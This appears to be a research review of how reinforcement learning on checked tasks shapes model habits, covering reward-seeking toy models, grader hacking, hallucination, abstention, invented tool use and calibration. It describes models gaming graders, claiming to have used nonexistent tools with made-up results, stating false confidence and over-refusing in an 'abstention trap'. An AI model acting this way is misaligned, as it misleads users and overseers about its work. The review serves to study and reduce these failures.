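Developers train models on many kinds of checked task. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore whether that variety favors reward-seeking. A reward-seeker is a model that habitually reasons about wanting to achieve reward across many environments (kinds of task, each with its own grading) and acts on that reasoning. A model could in principle score highly without representing reward at all, by memorizing good actions for every environment.

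For each environment, the toy model sorts attempts into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S the average reward of such attempts, and L the average reward of the others, which rely on skills local to that environment. The expected reward is

R = p × S + (1 − p) × L.

Training changes all three quantities. Increasing p raises R only while S is larger than L. If p starts out very small, almost every attempt practices local skill, so L rises quickly and may overtake S before reward-seeking becomes common.

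A made-up example shows how the variety of environments changes this. Suppose p is 1%, S is 0.6 and L is 0.4, and training adjusts the log-odds of each quantity in proportion to its effect on R. The initial push on reward-seeking is p(1 − p)(S − L), or about 0.002. The initial push on the local skill is (1 − p)L(1 − L), or about 0.24, which is 120 times as strong. Now assume that reward-seeking transfers fully between environments like this one, while local skills don't transfer at all. Each added environment then increases the push on reward-seeking everywhere but leaves the push on each existing local skill unchanged. With about 120 environments, the push on reward-seeking equals the push on each local skill. If p starts at 0.1%, this takes about 1,200 environments.

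The simulations in *Physics of RL* go beyond this first step of training and show the same pattern. The lower the starting probability of reward-seeking, the more environments it needs to dominate, and this relationship is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The pattern persists in simulations with up to 10,000 environments, where each environment has its own starting skills and transfer weakens with the distance between environments.

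The result depends on several assumptions:

- Reasoning about reward gives better scores on average than local skill does at the start.
- Reward-seeking transfers between environments at least as well as local skills.
- Every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and a single number describes the tendency in each environment.
- Effects from different environments simply add up, and getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't make reward-seeking attempts any better.

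The assumption about scores may not hold where the grading is sound. When a problem has one right answer and the program checks it exactly, thinking about the checker may not raise the score beyond what thinking about the problem achieves. The post warns against taking the details of the model seriously, and proposes experiments on language models in which researchers could set or measure the skill gap and the amount of transfer.

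The mathematics also implies that any pattern that helps across many environments, including careful checking, gains from variety in the same way reward-seeking does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favor about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. More varied RLVR may therefore produce more general habits, but we can't predict from this which ones will carry over to giving advice.

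### What the model was like beforehand

If several habits earn the same reward, the one that comes to dominate depends on the model's starting point. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with toy models that choose among three actions. Each update pushes an action in proportion to its advantage times its current probability. When two actions earn the same top reward, their advantages are equal, so the more common one gets the larger push and its lead grows with every step.

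Training can also reinforce a common action more strongly, for a while, than a rarer action with a higher reward. Geodesic imagines a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack that games the grader always works. Honest attempts therefore earn 0.8 on average and hacks earn 1. If the model starts with 10% honest attempts, 1% hacks and 89% failures, the average reward is 0.09. The push on honest attempts is 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.09) = 0.071 and the push on hacking is 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.009, so the model at first learns to do the work honestly.

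That lead doesn't last in the toy model. With 99% honest attempts and 1% hacks, the average reward is 0.802. The update is now +0.002 for hacking and −0.002 for honest work, so hacking slowly takes over if training continues. A good starting point delays the hack, and a developer who stops early enough may never see it.

Chance also affects the outcome, because real training estimates each update from a small sample of attempts. Geodesic's simulated runs started identically but ended in different places, depending on which action the model happened to sample first. The endpoints varied more with small samples and large updates. If language models behave this way, researchers can't learn much from one training run about which habits a method tends to produce.

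In another version, the model chooses among patterns of thought instead of actions. An aligned and a misaligned pattern do equally well in training but lead to different behavior outside it. Three simulated runs with different starting mixtures had indistinguishable training curves, so a developer watching the reward could not have told which would behave well outside training. Only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern did.

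Geodesic states that toy models don't prove that language models show these effects. It cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) that produced similar learning, though in models deliberately built with a mixture of patterns. For RLVR, the toy models suggest that a cold start could matter as much as the reward. A model that already admits doubt while solving problems may keep doing so, as long as this doesn't reduce how many answers it gets right.

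### Habits that stay in their context

Language models are also good at telling contexts apart, which is a reason to expect less spread. A model might learn to focus on passing the check when a program is grading it, and otherwise talk to people as it did before. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, instead of settling on one for everything. This finding is about problem-solving, but the same mechanism could apply to habits of conduct.

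Misconduct learned in training does not always seem to spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) trained on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model unless a prompt said that it would be graded. In other experiments, training on insecure code made a model's advice harmful in general.

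In *Puria's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, Puria (2026) argues that such confinement depends on the model recognizing when an automated grader is present and attributing the rewarded behavior to the grader's presence. Removing general knowledge about graders from a model might therefore backfire. Training would still reward following a checker to the letter, but the model might attach the habit to authority in general and apply it to people, paying less attention to what they meant. Puria presents this as a possibility, not as the most likely outcome.

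In the toy model with distances between environments, a confined habit transfers only a short distance. Researchers could look for this by giving a model the same requests for advice before and after RLVR, once with no sign of grading and once with a note that a program will score the answer. A change in both versions would be evidence of a general tendency, while a change only in the version with the note would be evidence of a context-bound habit and would show that training had an effect. The requests should range from those that resemble the training tasks, such as planning a household budget, to those that don't, such as how to talk to a grieving friend. If habits transfer by similarity, the change should shrink as the requests become less like the training tasks.

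The version without the note is hard to get right, because the model may still treat it as a test. Tidy questions that supply all the relevant facts look like benchmark items. Varying the tests helps, and this can be done at large scale for reinforcement learning agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) covers more than 100 training sequences and tests behavior in over 250 environments outside the training distribution. For advice, the closest equivalent would be to test with the vague, incomplete messages people actually send.

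## Training experiments on hallucination and refusal to answer

Researchers can test an open model, train it on checked problems, and test it again. Only the training run separates the two tests, so a change in behavior comes from that run. Many of these experiments measure abstention, which their papers often call refusal. (Declining a harmful request is a different behavior.)

### Refusal after training on competition mathematics

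Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on 40,007 competition problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specializes in mathematics, were base models that had not been trained as assistants. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were already assistants. The number before "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each run took 200 steps of PPO with 1,024 problems per step, so each problem came up about five times per run. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Every question also included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply always earned 0.

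The tests used three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematics word problems, 246 competition problems, and 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. With training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 30% of the word problems to declining 8%. Refusal fell for all four models on all three sets, in some cases by more than 80%. After training, the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models declined 1% and 9% of the factual questions, Llama declined 1%, and the small mathematics model declined 16%. No training problem had asked about facts of this kind, so the habit of always producing an answer had spread from mathematics to factual questions.

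One test problem shows how a model fills in missing information. The original problem asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1, given that the rest average 35 7/17. Song and colleagues removed the statement that the list starts from 1. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there had been 18 numbers, which the problem doesn't say, and answered 37. Four answers fit: 37 (erased from the numbers 27 to 44), 21 (from 18 to 52), 40 (from 10 to 61) and 7 (from 1 to 69). A model whose training had included unanswerable problems replied "I don't know". It wrongly explained that infinitely many combinations fit, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

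The measurements have some weaknesses. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counts as a refusal, so a model that points out the missing fact and then answers under a stated assumption counts as hallucinating, although many people would prefer that response. Refusal rates also averaged only 0 to 20% across the unanswerable sets early in training, so training mostly lowered a rate that was already low. The factual questions, like the training problems, asked for a boxed answer, and the models may have recognized a graded exercise. If so, the result shows that the effect spread across subjects but is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation.

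*KARL* (2026) describes a pilot study that used a 1-or-0 reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The model became more accurate, including on questions from outside the training set, but it stopped abstaining entirely.

### Adding problems that have no answer

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini edit competition problems in one of five ways: deleting a needed fact, making a needed fact vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem doesn't mention, or cutting the question. On these problems, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any answer earned 0. The reward for the other 90% stayed the same.

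The table compares each model after ordinary training with the same model after training on the mixture.

| Model | Declines unanswerable factual questions | Declines unanswerable word problems | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 94% | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% → 99% | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
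| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% → 70% | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% → 35% | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The unanswerable training problems were all mathematics, yet three of the four models began to decline most of the unanswerable factual questions. The good habit spread to a new domain, as the bad one had. Accuracy fell slightly on school mathematics and more on AMC 2023, an American competition, though that test has only 40 questions. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable. With 30%, it declined about 90% of unanswerable problems.

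The proportion matters because the reward makes declining a bet. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is one of the unanswerable ones, which make up a share u of the training set, and suppose it would solve the problem with probability p if it were answerable. Declining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p. Declining therefore pays if p is less than u/(1 − u):

- With 10% unanswerable problems, the model should decline anything it has less than an 11% chance of solving.
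- With 30%, the threshold is 43%.
- With 50%, it is 100%, so a model with no clue about which problems are faulty should decline them all.

Real models do have clues, but accuracy fell roughly as this predicts. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across the answerable tests dropped from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at 50% to 53%, perhaps because it spotted the faulty problems better.

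Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's edits and judged 87% of them correct. Some of the incorrect edits left problems that still had an answer, and training rewarded the model for declining to answer these even though it could have solved them. The two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which suggests that even specialists find it hard to tell whether an edited olympiad problem still has an answer.

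Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. That may be right for mathematics, where the models declined most unanswerable problems and still solved most of GSM8K. The evidence for factual questions is weaker because all the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to decline anything other than a well-posed calculation could score 99% on the unanswerable factual questions, but it would be useless for ordinary ones. The factual questions were also ones nobody could answer, such as where all aliens live, and declining those is easier than noticing that one has never learned a particular person's birthday.

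*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained two other base models on unanswerable, short-answer and long-answer questions. It found that teaching refusal was straightforward and didn't hurt performance on other tasks, which is some reassurance about over-refusal. In long answers, however, models avoided false statements by including less information, and the training had to counter that too.

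### When refusing takes over

Another way to restore refusal is to penalize wrong answers. *KARL* tested a fixed penalty of 1 point per error and found that the penalty could push the model into an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only errors and refusals. If seven attempts are wrong and one is "I don't know", which scores 0, the average reward is −0.875, so the refusal gets an advantage of +0.875 and each error gets −0.125. Training then makes refusal much more common before the model has found any right answers to reinforce. *KARL* describes the result as irreversible, and accuracy can end up lower than before.

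Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar collapse in their abstention runs when the penalty was four times the break-even value. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) mathematically derives the abstention trap and the opposite failure, in which refusal disappears. In both failures, the model stops trying the other option, so training can no longer reinforce it. The paper offers its results as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalize errors.

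*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate amounts considerably reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. First training the models on supervised examples of abstention sometimes helped them abstain when they should.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce hallucination when training checks the model's claims instead of only its final answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a second model to look up documents for each response and withhold the reward if the response contradicted them. The algorithm was GRPO, as in much RLVR. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short ones. The model also began to abstain when unsure, presumably because documents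 can't contradict an admission of ignorance. Training on a general quality score from a model judge instead increased hallucination on long answers. These results suggest that whether a model admits ignorance depends more on the scoring rule than on reinforcement learning itself.

### Invented tools

Many assistants can call tools, which are programs such as a calculator or a weather service. The model writes a request, the surrounding software runs it, and the result comes back as text. A model that lacks the tool it needs should say so. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using a test built from 296 tools. In one half, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. In the other half, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

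In one example of this hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to find a restaurant's address with a tool that didn't exist. It claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA. DeepSeek-R1 graded the responses, and it also counted a direct answer as invented if the question could only be answered with the missing tool. Before further training, the model invented a result or a tool in 34.8% of cases when it had no tools and 54.7% when it had an irrelevant one.

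Yin and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K alone. As its accuracy on school mathematics rose, so did both of its tool hallucination rates, although nothing in GSM8K involves tools. This is stronger evidence that the effects of training spread across domains than the refusal results on factual questions, because the test looks so little like the training. In the test with no tools available, the model saw only a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant and a user's request. The result still comes from one model and one small training set.

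Training on tool use raised the rates much further, and here the researchers tried to find the cause. They trained the same model on SynTool, a set of synthetic tool tasks, in two ways that differed only in whether it had to write out its reasoning before acting. The table also shows two attempts to fix the second of these models. One added an instruction never to use tools that the prompt doesn't provide. The other used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the better one. In the better response, the model said that a tool was missing or, if the tool existed, used it instead of refusing.

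| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward on tool tasks | Invents when no tool is available | Invents when only an irrelevant tool is available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| The same, told not to use missing tools | 0.44 | 87.5% | 98.9% |
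| The same, after DPO | 0.34 | 55.8% | 71.4% |

Yin and colleagues infer that the reasoning step, more than reinforcement learning in general, accounts for the increase. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that step, because the run without it also learned its task less well. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the run with reasoning. If models that get better at using tools also become more willing to use them everywhere, the better-trained model would invent more whether or not it reasoned in writing. All five rows rank in the same order by reward and by rate of invention, as we would expect if that explanation were right. Per unit of reward gained, the run with reasoning did raise invention about twice as much, but there is no reason to expect the relationship to be linear. A fairer comparison would use the reasoning run at the point where its reward was also 0.28.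 The researchers saved the model every 100 steps, so that comparison may be possible.

In the abstract published with the July 2026 conference proceedings, Yin and colleagues claim a "causal relationship" between enhanced reasoning and invented tool use, while the April 2026 revision of the paper describes the two as associated. The experiments support a narrower causal claim. The same model invented tool use more often after training on mathematics than before it, and the training is the obvious cause. It is still unclear which part of the training caused the increase.

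A decline in instruction following does not explain why the model invented tools. The reasoning-trained model lost only 2.6 points on one instruction-following test and 1.4 on another, while its score on an independent test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

They also compared the model's internal activations before and after training, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. After the mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. This fits the idea that training on one subject disturbs computations used for another. In the model trained on tool tasks, however, activations changed by about the same amount on mathematics and tool inputs. Lower similarity also shows only that activations changed, not that the change causes the hallucinations.

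Adding an instruction hardly reduced hallucination. DPO reduced it substantially, but the model lost about half of what it had gained on tool tasks and still hallucinated more often than before any training. Yin and colleagues see an unavoidable tradeoff between reliability and capability, but they tested only these two repairs, both applied after training had increased hallucination. The natural next step would be to include unanswerable cases in the reinforcement learning itself, which worked for refusal.

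### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, replace GRPO's equal credit for every token of an attempt. Their method is for questions that come with a set of documents, where the model has to combine several of them to reach an answer. A step is faithful, in their sense, if the documents needed for the answer support it. (The word has another common meaning, whether a chain of thought reflects how the model really reached its answer, which they don't test. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also uses the name FaithRL, for a different method.)

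The method has two parts, the first of which is a reward for the outcome. Before training, the researchers measure how often the model is correct, x₀, and how often it hallucinates, y₀. During training, a correct response earns y₀, an unnecessary refusal earns 0 and a hallucinated answer loses x₀. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was initially correct on 54.1% of the training benchmark and hallucinated on 32.8%, so answering beats declining only if the model is more than 0.541/(0.541 + 0.328) = 62% likely to be right. That is roughly its starting accuracy when it gave an answer, so the threshold is higher for models that start out more accurate when they answer.

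In the second part, a verifier checks each reasoning step against the list of required documents. If an attempt does better than its group's average, training reinforces only the supported steps. If it does worse, training penalizes only the unsupported ones.

Gui and colleagues trained on a benchmark that mixes answerable questions with ones whose documents lack a needed fact. They made unanswerable questions for two other benchmarks by removing one document. The table gives averages over all three. Refusing to answer an unanswerable question counts as correct.

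| Training | Llama correct | Llama hallucinated | Qwen2.5-7B correct | Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO, 1-or-0 reward | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| TruthRL, which also penalizes hallucinated answers | 81.2% | 13.1% | 82.2% | 9.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Even plain GRPO reduced hallucination here, by half for Llama and slightly for Qwen. That agrees with Song and colleagues' remedy, since training included unanswerable questions and rewarded declining them. But GRPO and TruthRL, which reward outcomes, did not meaningfully increase the share of reasoning steps that the evidence supported, while FaithRL raised it from 51.4% to 82.5%. A model can thus become much better at reaching right answers while about half of its reasoning steps remain unsupported, and someone who reads the reasoning to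 decide whether to trust the answer would be misled.

Some of the improvement carried over to mathematics. On GSM8K, which was not used in training, FaithRL was 14.6 points more accurate than the GRPO model. In correctly solved problems, 68.3% of FaithRL's steps were supported, against 52.3% of the GRPO model's, according to a language model that compared the steps with reference solutions. FaithRL's extra checking increased GPU time by about 14%. The larger obstacle is that someone has to list the required evidence for every training question. A question about whether to settle a lawsuit doesn't come with such a list, and two lawyers might draw up different ones.

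### Errors that people miss

In an unverifiable domain, the reader is often the only check on an answer, so it matters how many of a model's errors people notice, as well as how many it makes. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, using models that describe images and answer questions about them. A reader can compare the text with the picture and easily see that the model called a cloudy sky clear, but may be unable to tell from the photograph whether a boat is wooden.

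Sixty-five volunteers judged whether text matched image in a set of 2,728 items built for the study, with five people per item and 20 seconds each. Errors count as obvious if at least 80% of people caught them, and as elusive if at most 40% did, or if 60% did but took more than 12 seconds.

Ordinary accuracy-based training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 from 60.7% to 77.3%. But when ten people read 100 sentences containing an error from each version, without knowing which model wrote them, they caught 70% of the original model's errors and 60% of the trained model's.

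The accuracy figures suggest why people missed a larger share of the trained model's errors. Training removed 58% of the model's errors on items where the mistake is obvious, but only 36% where it is elusive, so the remaining errors were harder to spot. This could happen without the model learning to hide anything. Multiplying the error rate by the share of errors that people missed gives 39.3% × 30% = 11.8% for the original model and 22.7% × 40% = 9.1% for the trained one. This suggests that fewer errors got past readers in total, though the estimate is rough because the two factors come from different tasks. But if people learn from a model's visible mistakes how closely to check it, they may trust its individual sentences too much.

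Pang and colleagues' own method, DAPO-V, penalizes the model more for an error on an item that people find hard to judge. The penalty is proportional to the share of volunteers who got the item wrong, and training adjusts it to keep the total risk near a set level. The model's accuracy rose to 79.0%. Most of the extra gain over ordinary training was on elusive errors, where accuracy reached 65.1% against 56.8%. People caught 77.2% of the model's remaining errors and did so slightly faster. On two smaller models, DAPO-V beat ordinary training on elusive errors by 5.8 and 9.7 points. The human study covered only one model and 100 sentences from each version, so the ten-point fall after ordinary training could be partly chance. The study also concerns pictures, so its readers could see the evidence, which a client reading legal advice usually can't.

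### From small models to large ones

Song, Yin, Gui, Pang and *KARL* all trained models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Small models are useful for testing whether an effect exists and which change to the training removes it, because a researcher can train the same model five times with one thing altered. But they don't reliably show how large the effect is in a commercial system, because a small model knows fewer facts, which gives it more occasions to invent answers, and it fails more of its training problems.

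The limited evidence on model scale is mixed. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were easier to teach to refuse than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, although that model was also a mathematics specialist, and moderate rewards for "I don't know" worked better in larger models. But Tu and colleagues report that abstention dropped from V3 to R1, and Yin and colleagues found more invented tool use in released reasoning models of up to a trillion parameters than in their ordinary counterparts. The models in these pairs differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't replace a training experiment.

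The bigger difficulty is that the results depend heavily on the training recipe. Changing a tenth of the training problems raised the share of unanswerable factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined from 9% to 99%. If large models are anywhere near as sensitive, a developer's use of RLVR reveals little about whether its model admits ignorance, unless one also knows what share of the problems had no answer and how much reward the model got for saying so. Song and colleagues needed about 150 GPU-hours for a run on a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, which a university group can afford. A developer would probably have to run the same experiment on a model of R1's size.

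## Training experiments on stated confidence

A model that answers almost every question can still warn its reader by stating how sure it is. Someone deciding whether to sign a lease may find "about 60% likely" more useful than a refusal, provided that the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 60% of the time when it states 60% confidence. Plain RLVR neither rewards nor penalizes calibration.

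### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually obtain a model's confidence by asking it to state a figure after its answer or by computing one from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote. The computed figure measures how likely the model was to write that text, not how likely the text is to be true. When asked for the capital of France, a model might split its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and each wording would then look uncertain even though both give the same answer. Someone reading a model's advice sees only the confidence it states.

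The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 45 of them (75%) are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 55%, and 18 of them (45%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

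A model can have a low ECE without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time and always states 40% confidence has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one.

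The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time but says 90%, its expected penalty is 0.4 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.49. If it says 40%, the expected penalty is 0.4 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.24. In general, if the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call such a score proper. A model that always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, a useful baseline for the results below.

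### Confidence after plain RLVR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. After RLVR, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. AUROC was 0.50 and ECE equaled the share of wrong answers, as they would for a model that claimed to be certain every time. The untrained model's average confidence was already very high, though at most about 93%, so ECE fell because the model's accuracy rose toward its stated confidence.

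On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which again equals the share of wrong answers. Training on one kind of question had apparently taught the model to claim near-certainty on others.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and computed its confidence from token probabilities. On the 2024 AIME, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but accuracy rose by more, from 27.5% to 42.5%, so the gap between them narrowed. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, expected calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 for the computed confidence and from 0.435 to 0.372 for stated confidence.

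Ma and colleagues base their claim that RLVR worsens overconfidence on another measure, positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for computed confidence but fell for stated confidence. As they define it, positive calibration error is part of ECE and can't be larger, yet 0.362 is larger than the ECE of 0.248. They may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone. In that case, training left fewer answers overconfident but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy in those that remained.

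Ma and colleagues also explain why RLVR should push token probabilities toward certainty. A model can earn the maximum 1-or-0 reward by giving the same right answer every time, so the reward gives it no incentive to stay uncertain. Their conclusion that the best policy must put all its probability on a single response is too strong, because spreading it over several right responses earns just as much. Their argument also doesn't cover stated confidence, which the reward doesn't score.

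### Rewarding calibration

Damani and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward:

R = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when the model states q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² grows with p, the model also earns more on average by giving the answer most likely to be right.

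Other proper scores can remove this second incentive. Under the logarithmic score, a model that accurately states 40% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.67, which outweighs its expected reward of 0.4 for being right. It would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which incurs no penalty.

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%, less than a point below plain RLVR. Most of the drop in ECE came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues only prompted the plain RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, ECE fell to 0.34.

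In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model for two confidence scores, one for its answer and one for the reasoning behind it. When the answer is right, the reward penalizes a gap between the two scores, so the model shouldn't give full confidence to a lucky answer from doubtful reasoning. When the answer is wrong, the penalty grows with the model's confidence in its reasoning.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models asked to state their confidence as a number tend to give the same few numbers, so right and wrong answers often share the same confidence. The paper's method, CREDO, instead reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and measures confidence as the probability of the first relative to the second. Because this figure varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly rather than through a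 reward. The training target is halfway between the outcome of the attempt and the success rate of its group. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts where confidence and outcome disagree, such as a confident mistake.

The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by its ECE, on the kind of task it trained on. The last column also includes DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately.

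| Study and model | Task | Plain RLVR | RLCR | Newer method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 | |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | DCPO: 60.8%, 0.13 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | RL-ARC: 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from R1 | Mathematics | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | RL-ARC: 56.7%, 0.25 |
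| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 | CREDO: 75.2%, 0.10 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Code | 58.1%, 0.18 | 55.3%, 0.08 | CREDO: 60.0%, 0.06 |

RLCR reduced ECE in every row and lowered accuracy by between half a point and seven points. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict in training. A model's more confident answers tend to be right more often, so reinforcing right answers also raises confidence, while calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. Judging by their figures, though, much of the loss in their runs seems to come simply from requiring the model to state a confidence. The plain GRPO model scored 60.4% in the ordinary setup but 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence, and the latter score is within a point of RLCR's.

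The ranking of the newer methods is less certain, because each one performs best in the paper that introduces it. DCPO cut the error of stated confidence by about two-thirds in Ma and colleagues' tests. When Fan and colleagues ran it on the same model and a similar set of benchmarks, its expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics was 0.22, slightly worse than plain GRPO's.

### Calibration on other kinds of question

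For advice, what matters is whether calibration survives a change of subject. The next table gives ECE on questions unlike the training questions.

| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | Before | Plain RLVR | RLCR | Newer method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Mathematics, science, trivia, common sense | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Reasoning and factual questions | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | RL-ARC: 0.16 |
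| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Reasoning and factual questions | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | RL-ARC: 0.17 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Mathematics and factual questions | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.20 | RL-ARC: 0.16 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Code | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | CREDO: 0.14 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Code | Mathematics | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.17 | CREDO: 0.12 |

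Plain RLVR left calibration the same or worse in the first four rows and improved it in the last two. One difference is the change in accuracy. In Fan and colleagues' tests, training on code raised accuracy on mathematics from 43.9% to 56.4%, which made the model less overconfident. In Lee and Lee's tests, training Qwen3-8B on mathematics lowered its accuracy on the other questions from 51.4% to 47.2% and raised its stated confidence. The prompts may also matter. Fan and colleagues told the model to point out steps that could be wrong before stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced the plain RLVR model's error on unfamiliar questions from 0.46 to 0.39.

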